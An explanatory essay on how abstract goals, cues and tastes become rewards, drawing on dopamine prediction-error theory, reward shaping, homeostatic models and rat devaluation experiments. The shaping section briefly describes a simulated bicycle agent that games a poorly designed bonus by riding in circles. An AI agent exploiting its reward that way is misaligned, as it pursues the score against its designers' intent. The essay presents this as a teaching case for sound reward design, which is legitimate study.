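# How symbols and abstract goals come to act as rewards in people, animals and artificial agents

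## What it means for something to be a reward in itself

In psychology, a reward is an outcome that makes an animal or a person more likely to repeat whatever brought it about. Food is a reward for a hungry rat and water for a thirsty one, which makes biological sense because an animal indifferent to both would soon die. People also put years of effort into outcomes with no biological use, such as a mathematical proof or the victory of a political party that will never benefit them personally. Psychologists, neuroscientists and designers of artificial agents have reason to ask whether such outcomes become rewards in themselves or attract people only because people expect them to lead to something else.

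In *Why Choose This Book?* (2006), the neuroscientist Read Montague discussed how ideas can act as rewards. Montague's examples included the wish to solve Fermat's last theorem and the mass suicide of the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members, as Scientific American's *Free to Choose* recounts, expected to join a spaceship near Comet Hale-Bopp. Montague called the human capacity to value such things a "behavioral superpower" and wrote, in a passage quoted in American Scientist's 2007 review, that "we can choose to veto our instincts for survival based on an idea". The proposed mechanism involves dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain cells release. These cells respond when events turn out better or worse than predicted, and the rest of the brain learns from their response. Montague suggested that an idea can serve as the reward in this comparison. Because pursuing a bad idea as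 a reward could kill a person, Montague also supposed that strong filters control which ideas can become rewards, and that drugs, brain damage and perhaps advertising can make these filters fail.

Reviewers disagreed about what Montague was proposing. The philosopher Andy Clark, in a *Nature* review that *Are ideas like food and sex?* (2007) reproduces at length, took him to mean that an idea plugs straight into a "socket" that food and sex normally occupy, without being associated with either of them. The reviewer in *American Scientist* described a chain of associations instead. A monkey learns that a click comes before a slice of apple, so the click becomes rewarding. Whatever comes before the click can then become rewarding in the same way, and in people the chain can grow so long that an abstract idea outweighs food. On Clark's reading, an idea can be a reward in itself, whereas on the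 other reading its value comes, at least originally, from its association with a reward such as food.

Montague's own evidence is consistent with both. In the lecture slides *Reward Processing and Social Exchange*, Montague asks whether the brain can redeploy its reward machinery for "abstractly defined rewards (ideas)", then describes an experiment on trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor with $20 sends some of it to a trustee, the amount triples, and the trustee decides how much to send back. As the players came to know each other, the brain response associated with a trustee's intention to repay more generously occurred earlier, until it came before the investment appeared on the screen. Montague likened this to the way dopamine responses move from a reward to the cue that predicts it, and concluded that "abstractions gain reward status". But money was at stake in every round, so trust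 may have mattered to the players only because it predicted money.

### Seeking, and the act that ends it

The vocabulary for distinguishing ends from means is older than the neuroscience. In 1918 the zoologist Wallace Craig divided instinctive behaviour into two phases, appetitive behaviour and the consummatory act. According to Burkhardt's encyclopedia entry *Craig, Wallace*, Craig defined an appetite as "a state of agitation" that lasts as long as a particular stimulus is absent. Appetitive behaviour is the animal's flexible search for that stimulus. When the animal finds it, it performs a consummatory act, such as eating, then stops searching and comes to relative rest. Craig thought that animals had to learn much of the seeking, and that only the consummatory act was always innate.

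Craig's later work on fighting shows how the distinction applies to real behaviour. Writers of the time cited animal fighting to justify war. Craig observed that pigeons fight but do not look for fights or try to prolong them. They show distress when they cannot get food, water, a mate or a nest, but never when they lack an enemy. This suggests that pigeons fight to get rid of a nuisance.

A consummatory reward is an outcome that is valued for itself and whose attainment ends the search for it. If the term is to cover proving a theorem or winning an election, we must drop Craig's claim that the consummatory act is innate, because nobody is born with an act for finishing a proof. We can keep the pattern of search followed by rest, and the idea of value that does not depend on anything further.

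A primary reward is an outcome an animal values without having learned to, such as food when hungry. A conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral stimulus, such as a light, that an animal will work for after repeated pairing with a reward. The psychologist Francesco Rigoli asks which of the things people pursue are ends and which are only means. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) counts an outcome as an end if it has some value in itself, even if it is also a means: a person can enjoy running and also run for their health. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it obscures the distinction between ends and means. Someone who agrees to read out words in a laboratory while ignoring the colour of the ink has a goal, but may care nothing for the words and want only to feel capable or to please the experimenter. A goal-dependent reward is an outcome that is rewarding only because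 it matches a person's current goal, and it may stop being rewarding when the task is over.

### Reward and value

Rigoli uses the example of a chocolate bar in a fridge. The reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is in itself, here 10 for the chocolate and 0 for the fridge. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a given situation. If the person believes that opening the fridge will lead to chocolate nine times in ten, standing at the fridge door has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the door itself has a reward of 0. If a flatmate eats the bar and tells the person, the value of standing there drops to 0, but the reward for eating chocolate stays at 10.

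An observer who sees a person hurry to the kitchen every evening cannot tell whether the fridge door is rewarding in itself or valued only because it leads to food. The same is true of symbols and abstract goals, which people may chase because the reward function rewards them directly or because they lead to something else that it rewards. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006), in *Imaging Valuation Models in Human Choice*, describe values as "silent, stored numbers" that experimenters can reach only indirectly, through what the agent does. With an artificial agent, the engineer who supplied the reward function can look it up. Theorists usually credit evolution with supplying the animal equivalent, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes, but evolution left no record of it to consult.

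Values have to come from somewhere, and the most influential account of how a learner acquires them is temporal-difference learning. Older methods waited for the final outcome and compared it with the prediction. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, compared each prediction with the next one instead. The rule is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received on moving from one situation to the next, V(now) is the value of the situation just left, and V(next) is the value of the one just entered. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error: the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before. The learner then adjusts V(now) in the direction of the error. The version in Montague and colleagues also multiplies V(next) by a number between 0 and 1 so that distant rewards count for less, which the arithmetic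 below leaves out.

Suppose that, for the monkey with the apple dispenser, eating the slice gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any. Suppose also that the monkey fully corrects each prediction after a single error, though real learners take many small steps. The clicks come at random moments, so the quiet before a click predicts nothing, and the value of the quiet stays at 0.

| | Quiet → click | Click → slice in hand | Slice in hand → slice eaten |
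|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Second trial | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Third trial | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The error moves backwards from the eating to the click. By the third trial, the click produces the same error that the apple did at the start, though the click's own reward is still 0. If the monkey then learns that pulling a cord produces the click, the rule will strengthen cord-pulling just as if the cord had produced apple, so a stimulus that only predicts reward can still reinforce behaviour. (Engineers use this in potential-based shaping, which rewards a learner early for progress without changing which behaviour is best.) If the dispenser clicks and delivers nothing, however, the error on the second move is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the click loses its value. A click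 with its own entry in the reward function would still give reward.

Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys led neuroscientists to take this algebra seriously. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons in the classic experiments fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. The pattern is clearest in cells that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The striatum is deep in the brain and receives signals from the cortex as well as dopamine. On the usual account, the dopamine signal there changes which actions the animal will favour next time. Two regions at the front of the brain, the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seem to track the value of the available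 outcomes.

Some findings conflict with parts of this picture. Dopamine in the accumbens climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the simple rule does not predict, although a modified version can accommodate it. Experiments in which dopamine supports learning about neutral events, with no reward present, are harder to explain. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to drop it. This matters for Montague's proposal because, if dopamine also carries errors about things other than value, a dopamine response to an idea need not mean that the idea is acting as a reward.

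### Wanting and liking

People can report which things give them pleasure, but those reports don't fully show what they find rewarding, because pleasure and motivation can occur separately. Wanting is the motivational pull of a reward, liking is the pleasure of getting it, and the two depend on partly separate brain systems. The first evidence came from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum. They never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when an experimenter ran a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other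 people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" outside the large dopamine system.

An experiment with cocaine users shows especially clearly that people's reports about rewards can fail to match their behavior. The users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

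Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disputes so deep a division, arguing that a single specification of a reward, by genes or by learning, explains both why an animal works for it and the emotion the animal feels on getting it. That would be a simpler account, and the two usually do go together in ordinary life. But they can separate, at least in a damaged brain, as they did in the rats without dopamine. Rigoli treats the reward function as part of wanting because it concerns what drives choice. A campaigner may therefore hold a cause as an end without getting any joy from it, and someone who enjoys winning a game did not necessarily play in order to win.

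### Four tests

Observing pursuit alone reveals little about its cause. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) points out that an inborn response, a conditioned response, a deliberate action and a habit can look the same from outside, although different structures control them. Four tests narrow the possibilities. They apply equally to a rat that seeks a light and a person who pursues a cause, and with some adjustment to a machine.

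| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target teach new actions? | It can reinforce behaviour, so it does more than trigger an old routine | It only sets off behaviour that is already in place |
| Does it keep its value when what it leads to is devalued? | Its value has become independent of the later outcome | It was a means, and worth only what it predicted |
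| Does reaching it end the pursuit? | It was what the search was for, at least for the time being | It was a step towards something else, or the wanting has no natural stopping point |
| Does it engage the brain's reward circuits? | The older motivational system takes part | Something else may drive the pursuit, or the measurement was too coarse |

No single test in the table is enough to show that something is a reward in itself. The click in the monkey example passes the test of new actions, even though it only predicts the apple. Passing that test does rule out habit, because a habit needs repetition and a new action has not been repeated.

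Devaluation means making a reward worthless, by satiety or sickness, to see whether the behaviour that led to it continues. It is the most informative of the four because it directly tests the difference between a reward and a forecast of one, but it can mislead. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them then ate their fill. With the lever disconnected, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When presses delivered food again, the full rats tasted it without being hungry and gave up after a few trials. Until then they had not learned that food is worth little on a full stomach. An animal may keep responding because it doesn't know that the reward has lost its value, so the experimenter has to make sure that it knows. With people, it is more often hard to identify what to devalue. A hunger striker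 may want the admiration of comrades or a place in heaven, and an experimenter can't make a place in heaven worthless.

Craig's test is whether the pursuit stops once its object is attained. Eating stops the pursuit of food only until the next meal, so the test is fairly read as requiring a pause, even if the appetite later returns. Failing the test doesn't show that something is merely a means, since a drug user who wants another dose straight after the last one may still want the drug for its own sake.

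The brain test is the most likely to impress people and the easiest to over-interpret. By 2006, Montague and colleagues could list juice, money, art, branded goods, pictures of romantic partners and funny jokes as things that activate an overlapping set of brain regions, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This overlap doesn't show that they are all rewards in the same sense as juice, because a cue that merely predicts juice would also produce a response in those regions, for the reason given in the apple table.

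Even a temporary instruction can make the brain's value network respond to a poor item as if it were a good one. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick sometimes the best item in a set and sometimes the worst. The network tracked the chosen item's relative value only in terms of how well it fitted the instruction, so a poor item could register as good when the task was to find the worst. The network also tracked how rewarding the set was overall. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) found that prefrontal regions represented identical items differently depending on how useful each was for the current goal, alongside a second code for value that stayed the same whatever the goal. A response in these regions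 may therefore reflect a reward, a prediction of one, or a good fit with a temporary instruction. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change what the target leads to, or withdraw the instruction, and see whether the person still works for the target.

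## Sweet taste as an early estimate of what food is worth

Sweetness by itself does nothing for an animal's body. The animal needs energy, which its gut extracts only after it has swallowed, and by then it may have done several other things. Psychologists usually treat food in the mouth as a basic reward that clicks and fridge doors predict, but the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposes that taste is itself a prediction. In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) argues that the mouth and nose provide an immediate guess at what a food is worth, and that digestion later provides the true value, which can cancel the guess. He identifies the guess with liking and the later value with wanting, which would explain why the brain has two systems for what looks like one job.

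### Adding a guess to the prediction error

When a reward comes long after the action that earned it, the learner has to work out which action that was. Engineers who train artificial agents often help by adding small rewards along the way, which they call shaping, but these can easily backfire. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent learning to drive a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. To see why, suppose each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth for ever.

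Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a remedy. The designer gives each situation a number, φ (phi), which is high where good things are likely to follow, and rewards the learner only for changes in that number. The prediction error becomes

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

A step towards the goal still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so the round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Over a longer journey, the learner gains each intermediate φ on arrival and loses it on departure, which leaves only φ(end) − φ(start). If φ is 0 at the end, shaping lowers the total for every course of action from a given start by the same amount, φ(start), and whichever was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is sure to have this property. (If the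 learner discounts future rewards, the designer has to multiply φ(next) by the same discount.)

The added term speeds up learning because moving from a low φ to a high one produces a positive error immediately, even if V(next) is still 0. The learned V then settles at the true value minus φ, so V + φ equals the true value whether the guess was good or bad. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with no shaping whose values start at φ makes the same updates throughout. φ therefore works like an initial estimate that experience revises. Dayan keeps it as a separate term for food because taste processing and value learning depend on different brain systems.

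### A morsel that takes ten steps to digest

In Dayan's example, every trial begins in the same situation. With probability 0.3 the animal gets a morsel of food, and otherwise the trial ends with nothing. The morsel starts a chain of ten situations that ends with digestion, which gives a reward of 1. The starting situation is therefore worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The learning rate is 0.1, so the learner corrects a tenth of each error.

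Without shaping, the first morsel raises only the tenth situation's value, to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The second morsel raises the ninth to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the third raises the eighth to 0.001. The start's value doesn't change until the eleventh morsel, which arrives on average around trial 37, and then it rises by only a hundred-billionth. It takes more than 300 trials on average to reach half its proper level.

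With perfect shaping, φ is 0 at the start, 1 from the moment the morsel arrives until digestion delivers the nutritional reward, and 0 afterwards. The first morsel produces an error of 0 + [1 − 0] + 0 − 0 = 1, so the start's value rises to 0.1. During digestion φ stays the same and the error is 0. At the end the error is 1 + [0 − 1] + 0 − 0 = 0, because the nutritional reward exactly offsets the drop in φ. Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay. The start now reaches half its final value in about seven trials. Once its value has settled near 0.3, a morsel still produces an error of 0.7 and its absence an error of −0.3, and these balance out because absences are more common.

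Dayan doubts that the taste system could hold its estimate steady for as long as digestion takes. In a third version, φ falls gradually from 1 to 0 after the animal eats, and the nutritional reward is spread over five steps. If φ drops by 0.1 in one step, the error for that step is 0 + [0.9 − 1] + 0 − 0 = −0.1. In the simulation, the value at the start rose quickly, fell between roughly trials 200 and 400 as these negative errors propagated back, then recovered as the effect of the real reward followed. V eventually makes up for whatever φ lacks, so where φ has fallen to 0.4 and no nutritional reward has yet arrived, V settles at 0.6.

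| | No shaping | Perfect shaping | Decaying shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when the first morsel appears | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors while the animal digests it | 0 until the final 1 | 0 throughout | Slightly negative until nutrients arrive |
| Average trials for the start to reach half its value | More than 300 | About 7 | About 7, with a dip later |
| Final value of the start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

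To show what should happen when taste misleads, Dayan used the same arithmetic to simulate three flavours: one very sweet but not nutritious (φ = 2, r = 0), one nutritious but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), and one moderately sweet and moderately nutritious (φ = 1, r = 1). The very sweet flavour became attractive fastest. But when its φ fell from 2 back to 0, there was no nutritional reward to offset the drop, and the resulting error of −2 propagated back until it had cancelled the flavour's appeal. The nutritious flavour with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended up worth the most. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared these three flavours, so the result is a prediction.

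### Separating the mouth from the stomach

Experimenters can give an animal one substance to taste and another to digest. Each time the animal licks a flavoured liquid, a pump sends the other substance through a tube into its stomach. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) gave mice two flavours, pairing one with glucose sent to the stomach and the other with water. After six days of training, preference for the glucose flavour had risen from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced the midbrain dopamine cells of other mice throughout training, the preference hardly changed (48% before, 53% after). Silencing these cells did not make mice eat less of foods whose calories they already knew, so the cells seem to be needed for learning a food's worth rather than for acting on it.

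According to the 2021 review *Learning of food preferences*, infusing nutrients into the stomach can turn an inborn aversion to bitter or sour flavours into a strong preference. In Dayan's terms, a learned V has outweighed an unfavourable φ. The review also describes these preferences as resistant to extinction, so they persist after the infusions stop. The simple rule does not predict this, because a flavour that no longer brings nutrients should lose its value, just as a click without apple does.

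One possible explanation is that the nutrients changed φ itself, so that the animal now likes the taste. Illness can have this kind of effect, since animals come to dislike a food they ate before falling sick, even if the food was harmless. In people, labels and prices can also change how something tastes. But Dayan notes that nutrients change the pleasure of a taste much less than they change how strongly an animal wants the food. If so, the lasting preference is mostly wanting, and we still need to explain why it does not fade.

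Grove and colleagues also measured where the slow signal from the gut arrives. Dopamine began to rise about 48 seconds after nutrients entered the stomach. The rise occurred mainly in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what events signify, and was greater on the left side than on the right. Nutrients in the stomach produced no such rise in the striatum. When mice drank normally, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, peaked almost at once and then fell, as expected of a response to taste. The mouse brain therefore seems to handle the quick guess and the slow correction partly in different places, whereas Dayan's equation combines them into a single error.

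The researchers then replaced the nutrients with direct stimulation, giving mice a calorie-free flavour and, 20 seconds later, stimulating the dopamine fibres in this part of the amygdala. The mice came to prefer the flavour, but they would not work for the stimulation alone. The signal could therefore make a flavour more valuable without being a reward itself.

Researchers disagree about whether nutrients in the stomach can reward an action without an accompanying flavour. Grove and colleagues cite experiments in which animals learned to lick a flavoured liquid for stomach infusions but did not learn to press a lever for them. The 2021 review, however, describes mice that pressed levers or licked a dry tube to get sugar or fat in the stomach. Dayan also cites evidence that signals from the gut to the midbrain dopamine cells can sustain vigorous responding. The successful lever-pressing experiments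 favour Dayan's view that the nutrients are the real reward.

The delay between a flavour and its effects also matters. In pilot work by Grove and colleagues, mice learned nothing about a flavour from nutrients unless the two overlapped in time, whereas animals can connect a flavour with sickness that begins hours later. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) recorded from mice that drank a new flavour and received a sickness signal 30 minutes later. The flavour activated 34% of the recorded cells in the central amygdala, and almost all of them became less active once drinking ended. The sickness signal then selectively reactivated these cells.

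Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, describe a possible way for the brain to connect a flavour with its delayed effects. They found that certain brainstem cells release acetylcholine, a chemical messenger with long-lasting effects, in the same region when a mouse drinks something new and again when it later feels ill. This release helps the mouse learn to avoid the flavour. So, at least for poisons, the brain can link a flavour to a late consequence without keeping a φ high for the whole interval.

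### Pictures, which nobody digests

Dayan extends the idea, more speculatively, to aesthetic pleasure. Brielmann and Dayan propose that an animal benefits from senses that efficiently process whatever it is likely to encounter. In their theory, φ measures how well the animal's senses are tuned for this, and liking a picture is the rise in φ from looking at it.

Looking at a picture can raise φ in two ways. First, the senses adjust to the picture and will process similar ones better in future, which matches theories that trace aesthetic pleasure to learning. Second, the viewer comes to expect more pictures of that kind, which raises φ if they are already easy to process. This matches rival theories that trace the pleasure to ease of processing.

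Digestion eventually shows whether a sweet drink provides energy, but pictures have no obvious counterpart to digestion. Dayan says it is unclear how the brain would work out a picture's long-run worth, or whether it does so at all. If nothing ever confirms or cancels the brain's estimate, liking a picture is hard to distinguish from finding it rewarding in itself. The same difficulty would apply to a symbol or a cause.

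### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead of the food. An animal has to keep its temperature, water, glucose and so on close to certain set points. Keramati and Gutkin define drive, D, as the distance between the body's current state and these set points, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

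r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that drive is the square of the shortfall, one of the forms the theory allows, and that an animal drinks 4 units of water. If it was 10 units short, the reward is 10² − 6² = 64. If it was 6 units short, the same drink gives 6² − 2² = 32. If it was only 2 units short, it overshoots by 2 and the reward is 0, and if it was not short at all, the reward is −16. A reward function therefore can't represent the value of a drink of water with a single number, because that value depends on the animal's state.

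This reward is the difference between two levels, like Ng's shaping term, and the intermediate levels cancel in the same way when the rewards are added up. If the animal values the distant future as much as the present, only its first and last bodily states matter, so a long famine followed by a recovery earns as much reward as steady health. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discounting of the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to balance. They suggest that this is why animals discount.

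Digestion is too slow to provide the reward at the moment of eating, so Keramati and Gutkin also treat taste as an estimate, in their case of how much the food will reduce the drive. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. The animals whose yellow key delivered water to the mouth quickly switched to it, but those whose yellow key delivered the same amount straight to the stomach never did. Yet when other animals received water by both routes in varying proportions, they stopped once they had taken in a certain total, regardless of the route.

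By definition, a consummatory reward both reinforces an action and satisfies a need, but here the two effects had different sources. The animals learned a new action from water in the mouth, but they stopped searching only when water reached the body. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the consummatory reward for thirst is the taste or the water itself.

The estimate also helps Keramati and Gutkin explain why food injected into a vein reduces hunger but does not reward the animal. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, could not explain this. Keramati and Gutkin propose that food the animal cannot taste produces an estimate of zero, and so no reward. They propose that saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much it will meet the animal's needs.

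The theory is less convincing on very palatable food. To explain why people go on eating it when full, the model includes a bonus, T, unrelated to bodily need, which makes the simulated eater settle above its set point. But T makes the food rewarding for a reason outside the theory, so adding it comes close to conceding that taste can be a reward in itself. Dayan also questions how much taste drives overeating, citing experiments suggesting that overeating depends mainly on what the gut detects and much less on the appeal of sweet and fatty flavours.

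### Reflexes, and the three answers compared

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI systems safe, argues in *(Appetitive, Consummatory) ≈ (RL, reflex)* that Craig's two phases depend on different mechanisms. In his account, animals learn appetitive behaviour by reinforcement, while consummatory behaviour usually consists of inborn motor programs stored in the brainstem. A mother rat will climb over a barrier or walk round it to reach a pup outside the nest, and that flexibility is a sign of reinforcement learning. Swallowing isn't flexible in this way, and people don't learn by trial and error which muscles to use for vomiting.

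Byrnes cautions that if there is only one good way to do something, every rat may learn it early, and the behavior will look like a reflex. He adds that learning can determine when an animal starts an inborn program without affecting how it runs, and that human sex, which varies widely, does not fit neatly into either the learned or the inborn category.

The mapping concerns actions, so it does not by itself explain why eating is rewarding. Byrnes addresses this in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*, which he presents as his own view, not the consensus in neuroscience. In his account, a learned system estimates how good a plan is, and circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, largely fixed by the genes, either keep that estimate or replace it. They can use taste, hunger and pain to do so. For example, an animal may have learned that a signal means an unpleasantly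 salty taste, but if it is short of salt, these circuits can make the signal attractive anyway. Keramati and Gutkin's theory implies the same, since salt reduces the drive only of an animal that lacks it.

In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes identifies these circuits with the brain's reward function and argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, derive from it directly or indirectly. For Byrnes, eating when hungry is rewarding because an inborn circuit makes it so. Evolution may have built the circuit because sweet things tend to contain energy, but the animal does not have to be predicting energy when it enjoys the taste. Dayan, by contrast, treats the taste as a prediction that later signals from the gut can override. Keramati and Gutkin place the ultimate reward in the body's return to balance, though the brain learns from an estimate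 of that return.

Signals from the gut may also be imperfect estimates of what food is worth. Fructose is useful to the body and can taste sweeter than glucose, but Dayan notes that it produces little of the wanting that follows other sugars. Grove and colleagues found that glucose in the gut raised dopamine in the amygdala by acting on a particular sensor. Fructose, which does not activate this sensor, did not raise dopamine there. The gut therefore detects certain molecules that usually indicate nutrition, as the tongue does, but later and more accurately.

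Dayan considers an extreme version of the theory, in which there is no external reward (r is always 0) and evolution has given animals a φ that estimates something like how long they can expect to live. Changes in that estimate act as the reward. On this version, even a full stomach is rewarding only because it predicts a longer life. So if food counts as a real reward, money or a finished proof can too, even if its appeal began as a prediction of something else.

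The three accounts differ most clearly over a sweetener that never provides energy. Dayan predicts that, with enough experience, it will lose the value its taste gave it. If the inborn circuits Byrnes describes respond to sweetness itself, a hungry animal should keep finding it rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin can accept either outcome, since they allow the brain to learn its estimates or inherit them.

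The existing evidence is mixed. Grove and colleagues found that amygdala cells in mice responded less to the sweetener sucralose within a single session of licking it, while responses to sugar held steady, as Dayan's account would predict. But Dayan also cites an experiment where sucralose and sugar released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum. That result is equally consistent with the brain using sweet taste as an early estimate of a food's worth and with it treating sweet taste as a reward whatever follows.

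## A signal that rats work for after the food has been spoiled

A light that regularly comes on just before food can become a conditioned reinforcer for a rat. The glossary of *The amygdala* describes the standard test, in which the animal gets one lever that produces the cue and another that produces nothing. Neither lever delivers food, but the rat learns to press the one that produces the cue.

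The rat may still be pressing in the hope of food. *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) tested this by spoiling the food. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar dissolved in water. They then received the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, they could press a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar. A rat that wanted the cue only for the sugar had no reason to press, but the rats pressed anyway. Rigoli takes this as proof that the rats had come to value the cue for itself, apart from what it used to predict.

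### Eleven rats and a banana pellet

Two years later, Burke, Franz and colleagues ran much the same experiment on 11 hungry rats, reported in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Over two to three weeks of training, a 30-second cue came before three sugar pellets flavoured with banana, chocolate or grape. A control cue came with no food for most of the rats.

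The researchers then divided the rats into two groups. Rats in the first group could eat the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes, then received an injection of lithium chloride. After two or three rounds, they refused the pellets. The second group received just as many pellets and injections, but with pellets and injections on alternating days, and kept eating the pellets. The researchers did not present the cue during this stage.

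For the test, the researchers removed the food cup from the training box and gave each rat two new levers or chains to operate. One produced the food cue for one second, on average once every two times the rat operated it, and the other produced the control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred). Spoiling the pellets had no detectable effect (p > 0.62).

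Eleven rats are too few to rule out that spoiling the food weakened the cue a little. But 12 healthy rats in a second experiment gave the same result, and their preference for the food cue grew over the three days. The rats also knew that the pellets were bad, since they had refused them, whereas Balleine's well-fed rats had yet to learn that food was worth less to them. Rats keep pressing a lever for devalued food after long training but not after short training, and Rigoli points out that researchers don't yet know whether the same is true when rats work for a cue.

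The second experiment also included 12 rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, the region where nutrients in the gut raise dopamine in mice. These rats learned to expect food after the cue just as well as healthy rats did. But they worked no more for the cue than for the control, whether or not the food was spoiled. The damage reached a neighbouring part of the amygdala in many of them, so the exact site responsible is uncertain.

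### The flavour without the value

A food cue could attract a rat because it brings a particular food to mind, or because it has gained a general value that no longer depends on that food. Burke and colleagues separated these possibilities with a training method that relies on animals learning little about a cue when they already expect what follows it.

Five rats learned that one visual cue, A, signalled, for example, banana pellets and another, B, signalled grape. They liked the two flavours equally but could tell them apart. The researchers then added a new sound to each visual cue and gave banana pellets after both combinations.

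| New sound | Visual cue beside it | Pellets the rat expected | Pellets it got | What it could learn about the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | Banana | Banana | Nothing |
| Y | B | Grape | Banana | That it means banana, but not that it means anything better than expected |

The rats later worked harder for Y than for X, and as hard for Y as for A, so thinking of a particular food was enough to make them work for a sound. In a follow-up by Burke's group, published in full in 2008, healthy rats no longer worked for Y after the food was spoiled. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex would not work for Y at all, but worked normally for an ordinary food cue.

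This result strengthens Parkinson's by showing that spoiling the food can make a rat less willing to work for a cue if the cue only brings the food to mind. An ordinary cue keeps its appeal because it also has general value. Rats with the brain damage could not use the link from a cue to its particular food but still worked for a cue with general value, which fits this explanation. Rigoli concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the cue as a means to food, and that some other region must store the cue's value as an end in itself. The basolateral amygdala is a candidate, but no one has yet shown that it stores this value.

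### Two steps from food

If a light can become a reward by coming before food, a tone might become one by coming before the light. In Robert Rescorla's 1980 experiments, which Rigoli reviews, animals first learned that a light predicted food. They then heard a tone before the light, with no food, and began to respond to the tone as they did to the light. This is called second-order conditioning. When Rescorla then devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

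It seems odd that rats keep working for the cue further from food. Rigoli's explanation is that they treat the light partly as a means to food and partly as an end, but treat the tone only as an end, because it never came before food. A similar result with electric shock supports this explanation. Rats learned to fear a light that preceded a shock, then a tone that preceded the light. After the light had appeared many times without a shock, they no longer feared it but still feared the tone.

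The two experiments measured different things, so the vanished response to the light need not contradict Parkinson's finding. A rat may stop getting ready for food it no longer wants and still work to see the light. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports a related difference between rats that approach the cue itself and rats that go to the place where food will arrive. Only the approach to the cue persists after the food is devalued.

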